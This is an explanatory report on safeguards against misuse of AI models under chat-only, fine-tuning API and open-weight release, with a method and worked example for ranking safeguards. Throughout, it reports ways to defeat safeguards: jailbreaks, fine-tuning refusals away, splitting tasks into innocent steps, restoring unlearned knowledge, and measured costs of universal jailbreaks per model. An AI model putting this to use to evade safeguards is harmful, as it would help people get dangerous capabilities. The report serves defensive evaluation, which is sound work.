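# Choosing safeguards for open weights, fine-tuning APIs and chat-only access

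## Three ways to release a model and two kinds of safeguard

The developer of a large AI model can release it in three ways. It can let the public send messages to the model and read its answers, let customers train the model further on the developer's own servers, or publish the model as a file for anyone to download. Each option gives users more control than the one before, and more ways around the developer's safeguards against misuse. These safeguards range from training a model to refuse dangerous requests to checking a customer's passport. Which of them still work depends heavily on how the developer released the model.

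### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers and software that uses them to turn input text into output text. Each number, called a weight or parameter, sets the strength of a connection between two units of the network. The weights are learned in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. The resulting base model has a good deal of knowledge about chemistry and biology and no built-in tendency to withhold it.

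In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the base model further, on worked examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Anyone who can change the weights can fine-tune a model for any purpose, and doing so is cheap compared with building one. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch, while researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger one. Much of the trouble with safeguards comes from this gap, because users start with a model whose most expensive training the developer has already paid for.

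Inference is the use of a trained model, as when someone types a question and the network computes an answer. It ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. Inference happens on the computers that hold the weights, so whoever runs those computers also decides what else happens around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Someone who obtains only a model's weights doesn't get the rest of the system.

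### The three release modes

| | Chat-only access | Fine-tuning API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sees | Answers | Answers, and the effect of the user's own training data | The weights themselves |
| The user can change | The prompt | The prompt, and a private version of the model through the provider's training service | Anything, weights included |
| The user keeps | Text | Text | A full working copy |
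| The provider observes | Prompts and answers | Prompts, answers, training data and the tuned model | Little beyond download counts |
| The provider can update | The model, for everyone at once | The filters and base model, and what training it allows | Nothing on users' machines; it can only publish a new version |
| The provider can withdraw | The model | The model and every tuned version of it | The download page |

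Under chat-only access, users send prompts through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them. Because the model runs on the provider's machines, a correction reaches everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found the updated model excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Providers also retire hosted models for commercial reasons. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but keeps the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. Users still keep the model's answers, which they can use to train another model, a technique called distillation.

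With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads training data, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting version through the API. The customer has changed the weights without ever holding them. That puts weight changes in the hands of outsiders for the first time, but the provider can read the data beforehand, test the tuned model afterwards and switch it off later. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whatever their customers had built on them. (The company is also winding down self-serve fine-tuning as a whole, with no new training jobs from 6 January 2027.)

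Open weights means the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run, inspect, alter and share the model, even offline. People often call such models "open source", but most developers keep back the training data and training code, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight". These models trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They also spread widely. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Because users hold their own copies, OpenAI could not have undone that release as it undid the GPT-4o update.

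### Graded release, and products in between

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the more controlled approach. Shevlane argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can offer the tool while keeping the information. Structured access needs use controls, which govern who uses the system and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from altering the system to escape the use controls. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Both works date from the GPT-3 period, and their vocabulary has aged better than their examples. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI was still planning to offer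 fine-tuning through an API.

Many products fall between the three modes. Some developers "gate" a download, giving the weights only to people they approve, though Solaiman warned that recipients can pass the files on. In a split deployment, the developer publishes some layers of the network and keeps the others behind an API. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) lists this approach among the open technical problems. Another company can take an open-weight model and offer it as a chat service. Its users then have chat-only access, but the original developer has no control over the filters.

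A model's release mode can also change without its developer choosing to change it. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted phase. Theft would have the same effect on a closed model, although there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### The adversary

How good a safeguard has to be depends on who is trying to get past it. One possible adversary is a small group with modest money and skill that wants help with a biological weapon. Its members can pay for subscriptions and rent some computing time, but none of them has worked with dangerous pathogens. Developers have roughly this kind of group in mind. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) explains that some companies' safety frameworks name capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient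 safeguards, such as being able to give people with only basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. It is hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, would still stop the group. A state weapons programme would be a less useful test case because it has its own experts and needs a chatbot much less.

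The group's options depend on how the model is released. With chat-only access, the provider can monitor and close the group's account. A fine-tuning API lets the group try to train away the model's refusals, but on the provider's servers and with data the provider can read. With open weights, nobody monitors the group, and the obstacle is hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they also note that one person can strip the safeguards from a model and share the result with many users, so the group may be able to skip the fine-tuning and need only the means to run the model.

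### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A weight-level safeguard is built into the model's parameters, so every copy of the weights includes it. A user can get around it only by changing the model or finding inputs on which the safeguard fails.

Refusal training is the most familiar kind. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of refusals, such as declining a request for bomb-making instructions, or rewards refusals using ratings from people or other AI systems. This training alone may teach the model little more than which requests to refuse. A more ambitious aim is to give the model durable values, meaning trained dispositions that survive later fine-tuning, including unwillingness to help with serious harm. Such a model would still be unwilling after a new owner had retrained it for customer service, and ideally after someone had tried to train out the unwillingness.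 It is unsettled whether current methods can achieve this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists how models learn goals and how those goals persist among the open questions.

Knowledge removal instead aims to leave the model without the hazardous knowledge. A developer can filter the relevant documents out of the training data, or try to erase specific knowledge afterwards through further training, called "unlearning".

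An access-level safeguard is protection that the provider runs around the model. Classifiers are separate models that inspect prompts, answers or training data and block or flag harmful content. Some are general language models given a simple instruction to look for such content, and others are smaller models the provider has trained for the task. In monitoring, the provider reviews records of many conversations for patterns of abuse that a single exchange would not reveal. It can then suspend an account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Usage policies are the written rules on what customers may do. They have little force unless someone can detect and punish breaches, so they depend on monitoring.

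Data screening checks the data that customers upload to a fine-tuning API. The provider can remove bad examples, send doubtful ones to a human reviewer or reject the whole set. Knowledge removal may also involve running a classifier over training data, but it does so before pre-training to limit what the model learns, whereas screening protects an already trained model from harmful fine-tuning.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify who a customer is before the provider grants access, as banks do. They make trusted access possible, in which vetted users get capabilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. For example, a provider might give verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for vaccine work.

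*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, separates model-based safeguards from "scaffolding", such as filters, and from procedures, such as KYC checks. Grouping the last two together is more useful for choosing a release mode, because both need a provider between the user and the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, and the institute thinks this worthwhile against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but any user can leave the filter off. A developer can also put a usage policy in the licence for open weights, but will not see most breaches of it.

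### Refusing and not knowing

Weight-level safeguards either leave hazardous knowledge in the weights and govern its use, as refusal training and durable values do, or remove that knowledge. Most of the later discussion of open weights depends on this distinction.

Suppose the group asks a refusal-trained model how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the model declines. The model may still be able to answer, because current safety training changes surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities", according to the Frontier Model Forum. The group would then only need to get the model to respond, not teach it any biology. It could use a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to slip past the refusals, or fine-tune the refusals away where the release mode allows it. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs is sometimes enough.

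Durable values would make it harder to misuse a model by fine-tuning it. But the model would still have the dangerous knowledge, and it can act on its values only if it can tell what it is being asked to do. People can get help with a harmful task that a model would refuse by splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and even values that fine-tuning could never remove might not prevent this.

If the model really lacks the knowledge, the group cannot get it by persuading the model or disguising its requests. The group has to supply the missing material itself, by pasting documents into the prompt or fine-tuning on them. This requires finding the right documents and recognising them as right, which people with little training are bad at. The protection is not absolute, because a model may infer some of the removed knowledge from related material that stayed in.

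The two kinds of safeguard are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that targeted fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore it with fairly modest effort. If it does, the knowledge was probably still in the weights and the model had only stopped showing it. A developer's name for a method therefore matters less than how much money, data and skill someone would need to restore the capability. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if they would need a lot.

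Removing knowledge from a model affects every user, so a model that lacks knowledge of pathogens is no more useful to a vaccine researcher than to the group. Refusals can distinguish between requests, though they do so clumsily and sometimes turn away people with ordinary medical questions, while access-level safeguards can distinguish between people. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who did not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. Instead of deleting medical text from the training data, the developer could vet users and turn away anyone who planned to use the model that way, but only for as long as the developer kept the weights.

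## How to find out which safeguard is doing the work

Developers usually combine several of these safeguards, and a list of them doesn't show which ones matter. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model, using an automated search for prompts that would get harmful answers. The search succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no added safeguards, 3% with only a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, and 2% with all seven safeguards. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference on their own. The full set also blocked 83% of a sample of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the classifier alone.

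A safeguard's protective load is how much the chance of successful misuse would rise if the developer removed it and kept the rest. Nuclear engineers have used a similar measure since the 1980s. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines a safety feature's "risk achievement worth" as how much risk would rise without the feature, and its "risk reduction worth" as how much risk would fall if the feature never failed. Someone choosing safeguards needs both measures, because improving a safeguard may reduce risk only slightly even if removing it would increase risk a lot.

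AI developers have only started to work this way. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask companies to publish test results with and without their safeguards, which would show the safeguards' combined effect. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are also modeling the remaining risk and checking which factors affect it most. Measuring each safeguard's effect takes a more detailed comparison.

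### The procedure

The assessor begins by specifying the harm, the actor and the actor's budget, because without these nobody can judge whether a safeguard that costs $5,000 to defeat is strong or weak. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly recommends that developers start from the requirements their safeguards must meet, and name the threat actors and assumptions behind them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for an imaginary hosted assistant. Its actor is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an effort counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

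Next, the assessor lists the actor's routes. The small group that wants help with a biological weapon could ask a hosted model directly, disguise its requests, split them into innocent-looking steps, fine-tune the model through an API, or download a model and change it. The list needs to be as complete as possible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that an incomplete risk model distorts measures of importance. If the assessor overlooks an unguarded route, the safeguards on the other routes will look more important than they are, because the group would go around them.

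For each route, the assessor then marks which safeguards the actor meets and which the actor can switch off. Someone prompting a hosted model meets refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and can't switch off the last two. Someone using a fine-tuning API also meets data screening, but can weaken the refusals. With open weights, the actor can leave out everything the provider would have run, including many defences against harmful fine-tuning. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts these defences by whether they act before the model reaches users, during the fine-tuning or after it. Those that act during or after fine-tuning need someone in control of the training, so publishing the weights removes them.

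Finally, the assessor removes one safeguard at a time while keeping all the others, lets the actor choose the best route again, and compares the chance of success with what it was before. Letting the actor choose again is easy to forget, but without it the assessor will miss any case where removing a safeguard makes a different route the best one.

The same safeguard can also look important or almost useless depending on how you remove it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway that checks the calls AI agents make to outside tools. Its early stages send borderline inputs to a classifier, and by default the gateway blocks whatever remains unresolved. They ran 25,000 prompts through the gateway and switched the classifier off in three ways. Treating the borderline inputs as approved at that stage changed 674 decisions, leaving them unresolved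 changed 135, and using the gateway's own fallback for a missing classifier changed only 12.

Their remedy is to leave the component in place and make it answer "harmful" every time, then "harmless" every time. Those two runs showed that the classifier's answers could affect at most 152 inputs, all of them attacks. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier also barely changed the results, because the gateway's rules let so few inputs through based on the classifier's answer. The equivalent test for a chat service is to make the classifier approve everything while the refusals and monitoring run as usual.

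A common shortcut is to remove safeguards one after another without putting any back. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a system for protecting small language models, attacks succeeded on 0.25% of 400 harmful prompts with every safeguard in place, on 6.75% after one round of removing its input and output checks, and on 16.5% after the next. The success rate rose by a factor of 27 and then by a factor of 2.4, but these factors don't measure how much each check contributes, because the second comes from an already weakened system and both might differ if the order were reversed. Putting each safeguard back before removing the next avoids this problem.

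### Hosted models: multiplying the pass rates

When the provider runs the model, an attempt at misuse has to get past every layer on its route. If p₁ is the chance of getting past the first layer, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on, and the layers fail independently, then the chance of getting through is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Most arguments for layered safeguards rest on this arithmetic, although, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, they do so one time in ten, so nine of them add nothing.

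Real layers fall somewhere in between. For two layers facing the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, and the plain product is correct only when ρ is zero. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards on 560 actions by AI agents that a good check would block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The formula gives that rate when ρ is about 0.43.

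Layers tend to fail together because the same cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people wrote separately from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also describes a more recent study in which a majority vote among five programs from different AI models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that differences in how readily the model, without safeguards, complied with each harmful request explained 71% of the correlation between the weaker safeguards they tested.

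Using models from different companies helped little in Yang's experiment. Pairing a judge with fixed rules that match patterns in text helped much more. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. An independent layer can still be weak, though. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of mostly cloud-computing tasks they weren't written for, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get around them.

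Refusals and an output classifier are probably correlated layers, because both usually depend on a language model recognising a harmful request. A question that passes convincingly as vaccine research may get past both. An identity check doesn't depend on that recognition, so it is less likely to fail on the same question.

Even if the layers aren't independent, the chance of getting through all of them is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second *among attempts that passed the first*, and so on. So testers should measure the classifier on prompts that have already beaten the refusals, not on a general collection of harmful prompts. Attacking the whole system is better still. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed their classifier and attacked the other six safeguards one by one, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of them. When they attacked all six together,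 57% got through, partly because some safeguards change the text that later ones receive.

Pass rates also depend on how many times the actor can try. Someone whose attempts succeed once in 500 times has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so Clymer and colleagues measure time instead of a single pass rate. They imagine testers working through a list of harmful requests and recording how long it takes to get each one answered. If a novice could make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. The novice's chance of success after that longer time is the same as after r/Q days with the unprotected model. On this account, safeguards work by making the attempt take longer than most novices are willing to spend.

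This approach also lets developers test some safeguards separately. If testers kept losing their accounts, they would have little time to look for jailbreaks. So in the main test the developer doesn't ban them, but tells them when it would have and adds time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that determines how much time to add.

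### Open weights: recovery cost against budget

With open weights, the provider runs no safeguards whose pass rates can be multiplied together. The actor has the model and can keep changing it, so protection depends on whether undoing the safeguards costs more than the actor's budget. These costs add up, unlike pass rates, which multiply. If one safeguard costs $1,000 to undo and another $2,000, the actor needs about $3,000, unless one round of training undoes both.

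Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer acts once, before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Passing a test that stops after a fixed amount of training therefore shows only that the safeguard survives that much. They suggest plotting "cost curves" instead, which show how harmful and how capable the model is as training continues. The assessor can then find the point where the model becomes both harmful and useful, and compare the cost of reaching it with the attacker's budget. The curves need to include capability because an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but has lost its skills.

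Someone outside the group may strip the safeguards and share the result, so the budget to compare with is that of the best-resourced person willing to publish a stripped copy.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the layers are independent unless noted otherwise. The group with little training and a modest budget makes one serious attempt to get help with a pathogen.

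Under chat-only access, the group has a 0.1 chance of getting past the refusals, 0.05 of getting past the classifier, and 0.4 of finishing before monitoring leads to a ban. Its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.002. Removing the refusals would raise this 10-fold to 0.02, removing the classifier 20-fold to 0.04, and removing monitoring 2.5-fold to 0.005, so the classifier reduces the group's chance of success the most.

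Now the developer adds a fine-tuning API, which gives the group another route. The group has a 0.3 chance of getting harmful training data past the data screening. The tuned model then refuses much less often, and complies with a chance of 0.8. The classifier and monitoring work as before. This route succeeds with a chance of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0048, which is higher than the 0.002 for plain prompting, so the group fine-tunes.

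Refusal training makes the group fine-tune, which means getting past the data screening. Without refusal training, the group would simply prompt the model, with a 0.02 chance of success, 4.2 times the original 0.0048. If the group fine-tuned anyway, removing refusal training would raise its chance only from 0.0048 to 0.006.

With open weights, the data screening, classifier and monitoring all have a pass rate of 1, so they stop no attempts. Suppose the developer has also given the model durable values and removed its knowledge of pathogens. Undoing the refusals costs $100, undoing the durable values costs $3,000 and restoring the knowledge costs $80,000. The total is $83,100, and the group has $30,000. If the developer had not removed the knowledge, the group would need only $3,100 and could afford the attempt. Dropping either of the other two safeguards would still leave the total above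 $80,000.

| Rank | Chat-only access (chance 0.002) | Fine-tuning API (chance 0.0048) | Open weights (cost $83,100, budget $30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classifier: 0.04 without it (×20) | Classifier: 0.096 without it (×20) | Knowledge removal: $3,100 without it, within budget |
| 2 | Refusals: 0.02 (×10) | Refusals: 0.02 (×4.2) | Durable values: $80,100, still over budget |
| 3 | Monitoring: 0.005 (×2.5) | Data screening: 0.016 (×3.3) | Refusals: $83,000, still over budget |
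| 4 | | Monitoring: 0.012 (×2.5) | Classifier, monitoring, data screening: no effect |

The ranking under chat-only access assumes that the layers fail independently. If failures of the refusals and the classifier have a correlation of 0.3, the chance of getting past both is about 0.025 instead of 0.005, and the group's overall chance is about 0.01 instead of 0.002. Removing the refusals then only doubles the overall chance, because the classifier already stops many of the same requests. Removing monitoring still multiplies it by 2.5, so monitoring moves up to second place, although neither it nor the refusals has changed.

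The example also shows how much durable values could add to the fine-tuning API. Suppose they cut the tuned model's pass rate from 0.8 to 0.2. The tuned route's chance of success falls from 0.0048 to 0.0012, but the group goes back to plain prompting, which still has a 0.002 chance of success. Risk therefore falls by a factor of 2.4, not 4. That factor is the risk reduction worth of durability, because even values that fine-tuning could never remove would do no better unless they also made the model harder to jailbreak. Perfect data screening would have the same limit, and doing both perfectly would still leave a 0.002 chance. To get lower, the developer has to improve the safeguards on the plain route, such as the classifier.

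Removing one safeguard at a time can also miss the combined effect of two safeguards. Suppose the developer has added the durable values. Without data screening, the group's chance doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, and without the durable values it rises to 0.0048. Without either, it is 0.016, eight times as high. The NRC's committee also warned that single parts of a nuclear plant may look unimportant even though the group they belong to is important. In an extreme version of the open-weights example, the durable values would also cost $80,000 to undo. Either they or the knowledge removal would then be enough to stop the group, so taking away only one would change nothing, and both would seem unnecessary. It is therefore worth removing safeguards in pairs too, at least when they protect the same route.

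### Common errors

A common error is to test a safeguard only against the attack it was built for. Alotaibi and Ahmed's clearest example is a filter that looks for unnatural text. It blocked every prompt that ended in gibberish found by a computer search, but none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. Even their one strong safeguard, the classifier, let through 19% instead of 3% when they switched to an attack in which another model kept rewriting its own prompts. The second attack used a thirtieth of the search budget.

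Weight-level safeguards have the same problem. Zloczower and colleagues applied six published defences against harmful fine-tuning to four open-weight models, then trained the models on harmful examples for longer than such tests usually do. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, although in a few cases it also lost much of its ability. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. At least one attack worked on every model while leaving most of its general ability intact. They also cite an earlier review, which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers put the best defences at several hundred. Developers tend to stop testing at the attack they had in mind, so independent tests deserve more weight.

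Assessors also count correlated layers more than once. The pass rates of Alotaibi and Ahmed's six weaker safeguards, each tested around the same model, range from 0.65 to 0.75. Multiplying them gives about 0.14, but the actual pass rate for the six together was 0.57. The model resisted about a quarter of the requests with no safeguard, and each of the six figures already includes that resistance, so the product counts it six times. Before multiplying, an assessor should check what was running when each figure was measured. A related mistake is to judge a layer by how well it does alone. Yang added rules to the rule-based layer, which cut that layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%. This did not improve the combined system, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

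Flags cause a similar problem because a flag doesn't block anything by itself. One of Yang's judges often referred cases for human review instead of blocking them, and five of the paper's conclusions depended on whether a referral counted as a catch. If nobody at a chat service reads the flagged conversations in time, monitoring has a pass rate close to 1, however many conversations it flags.

The most wasteful mistake is to ignore the easiest route. A developer with the fine-tuning API in the example could spend a year on durable values and lower the tuned model's pass rate from 0.8 to 0.05. But once the pass rate fell to about 0.33, the tuned route would be no better for this group than plain prompting, so further reductions would not hinder the group. Tests of the tuned model alone would still show steady progress. The easiest route may not even go through the developer's own model, if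 the group can get the same help from one that is already available.

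## Chat-only access: refusals, filters and enforcement

Under chat-only access, the provider can run every kind of access-level safeguard, and outsiders cannot retrain the model. The evidence on safeguards is also best for this kind of access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published tests of its classifiers since early 2025, and outside testers have attacked both its safeguards and OpenAI's.

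### One request through a hosted system

Suppose a member of the small group with little training opens an account and asks a hosted model how to grow a dangerous pathogen. An input classifier checks the prompt. If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the text as it is generated and can stop it partway. The provider also stores the exchange, and its software or staff can later review the account's history and warn the user, restrict the account or close it.

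| Stage | What it works from | What it catches that other stages tend to miss | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The whole conversation | Harms that nobody wrote a rule for | Requests that look legitimate |
| Input classifier | The prompt | Known kinds of attack, before the model has written anything | Prompts that look harmless on their own |
| Output classifier | The answer | Harmful content, however innocent the question looked | Harm spread over many ordinary answers |
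| Log review | Many conversations, sometimes several accounts | Persistence, and tasks split into steps | The first success, and anything the provider didn't store |
| Warning or ban | The account's record | It ends a series of attempts | People who come back with a new account |

The classifiers are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic made this point after a researcher shared outputs from a supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, its public flagship model of June 2026. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It then searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content out of the model. Only a provider that keeps records can run such a search, and outsiders have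 to trust its account of the result.

### What the classifiers stop, and what they cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's safeguards team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to scale up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each category, and the team added translated and reworded versions. They used these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops it if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

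The study's two main results come from different versions of this system. In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. But this prototype refused far more requests than the later version.

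The later version used smaller classifiers and a list covering chemical weapons, and the team tested it automatically on jailbreaks they had kept out of its training. With only the model's own refusals, 86% of attempts succeeded. Adding the classifiers cut that to under 5%, so on this test removing them would make an attempt at least 17 times as likely to succeed. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and led the system to refuse an extra 0.38% of real traffic. These increases were acceptable, but the long human test had been run on a different system.

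Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), closed most of that gap. It compared four designs. The oldest checked prompts and answers separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", checks each answer together with the question that led to it. The third uses a lightweight classifier to screen exchanges and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. The fourth replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals as it writes. The model computes those signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

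Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions from each system. The study counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
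| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on this last system. They took 30 hours to find their one high-risk jailbreak, and no method got all eight questions answered at half the detail. Part of the gain comes from less correlated layers, since the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

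The drop in cost is certain, but the gain in strength is less so because the testers found so few jailbreaks. If attempts succeed independently, a system as weak as the third design would have yielded at most one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about half the time, and one as weak as the oldest would have done so about one time in nine. The result also depends on who does the testing. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

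Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks that had worked against the oldest classifier design to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a hard science test. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An untrained group would struggle to spot the new mistakes. The drop varied, though, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

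SC Media reported that in Anthropic's automated tests of offensive cybersecurity tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6% on the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. In a public bounty programme, about 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on a single task. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version.

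### What outside testers found

All of those results come from the company that built the safeguards, and outside testing has been less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. The effort required did increase between two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend most heavily. In a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

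These are hours of expert time, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. Even so, seven hours is much less than two weeks, the minimum effort that counts as a misuse attempt in Clymer and colleagues' example. The institute also found that more capable models were hardly any harder to break. How hard a model was to break depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences.

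In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI measured those differences in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled jailbreaks from 67 mostly public building blocks and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

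| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-chosen | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes clear that the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound for this toolkit. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and that can matter. FAR.AI's test also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet a few months earlier the UK institute's experts had found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have repaired the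 weakness between the two tests, but a fixed set of known techniques will still miss things that a determined expert finds.

For a developer, the low prices matter as much as the high ones, because the group can always take the $58 route instead.

### Usage policies, monitoring and bans

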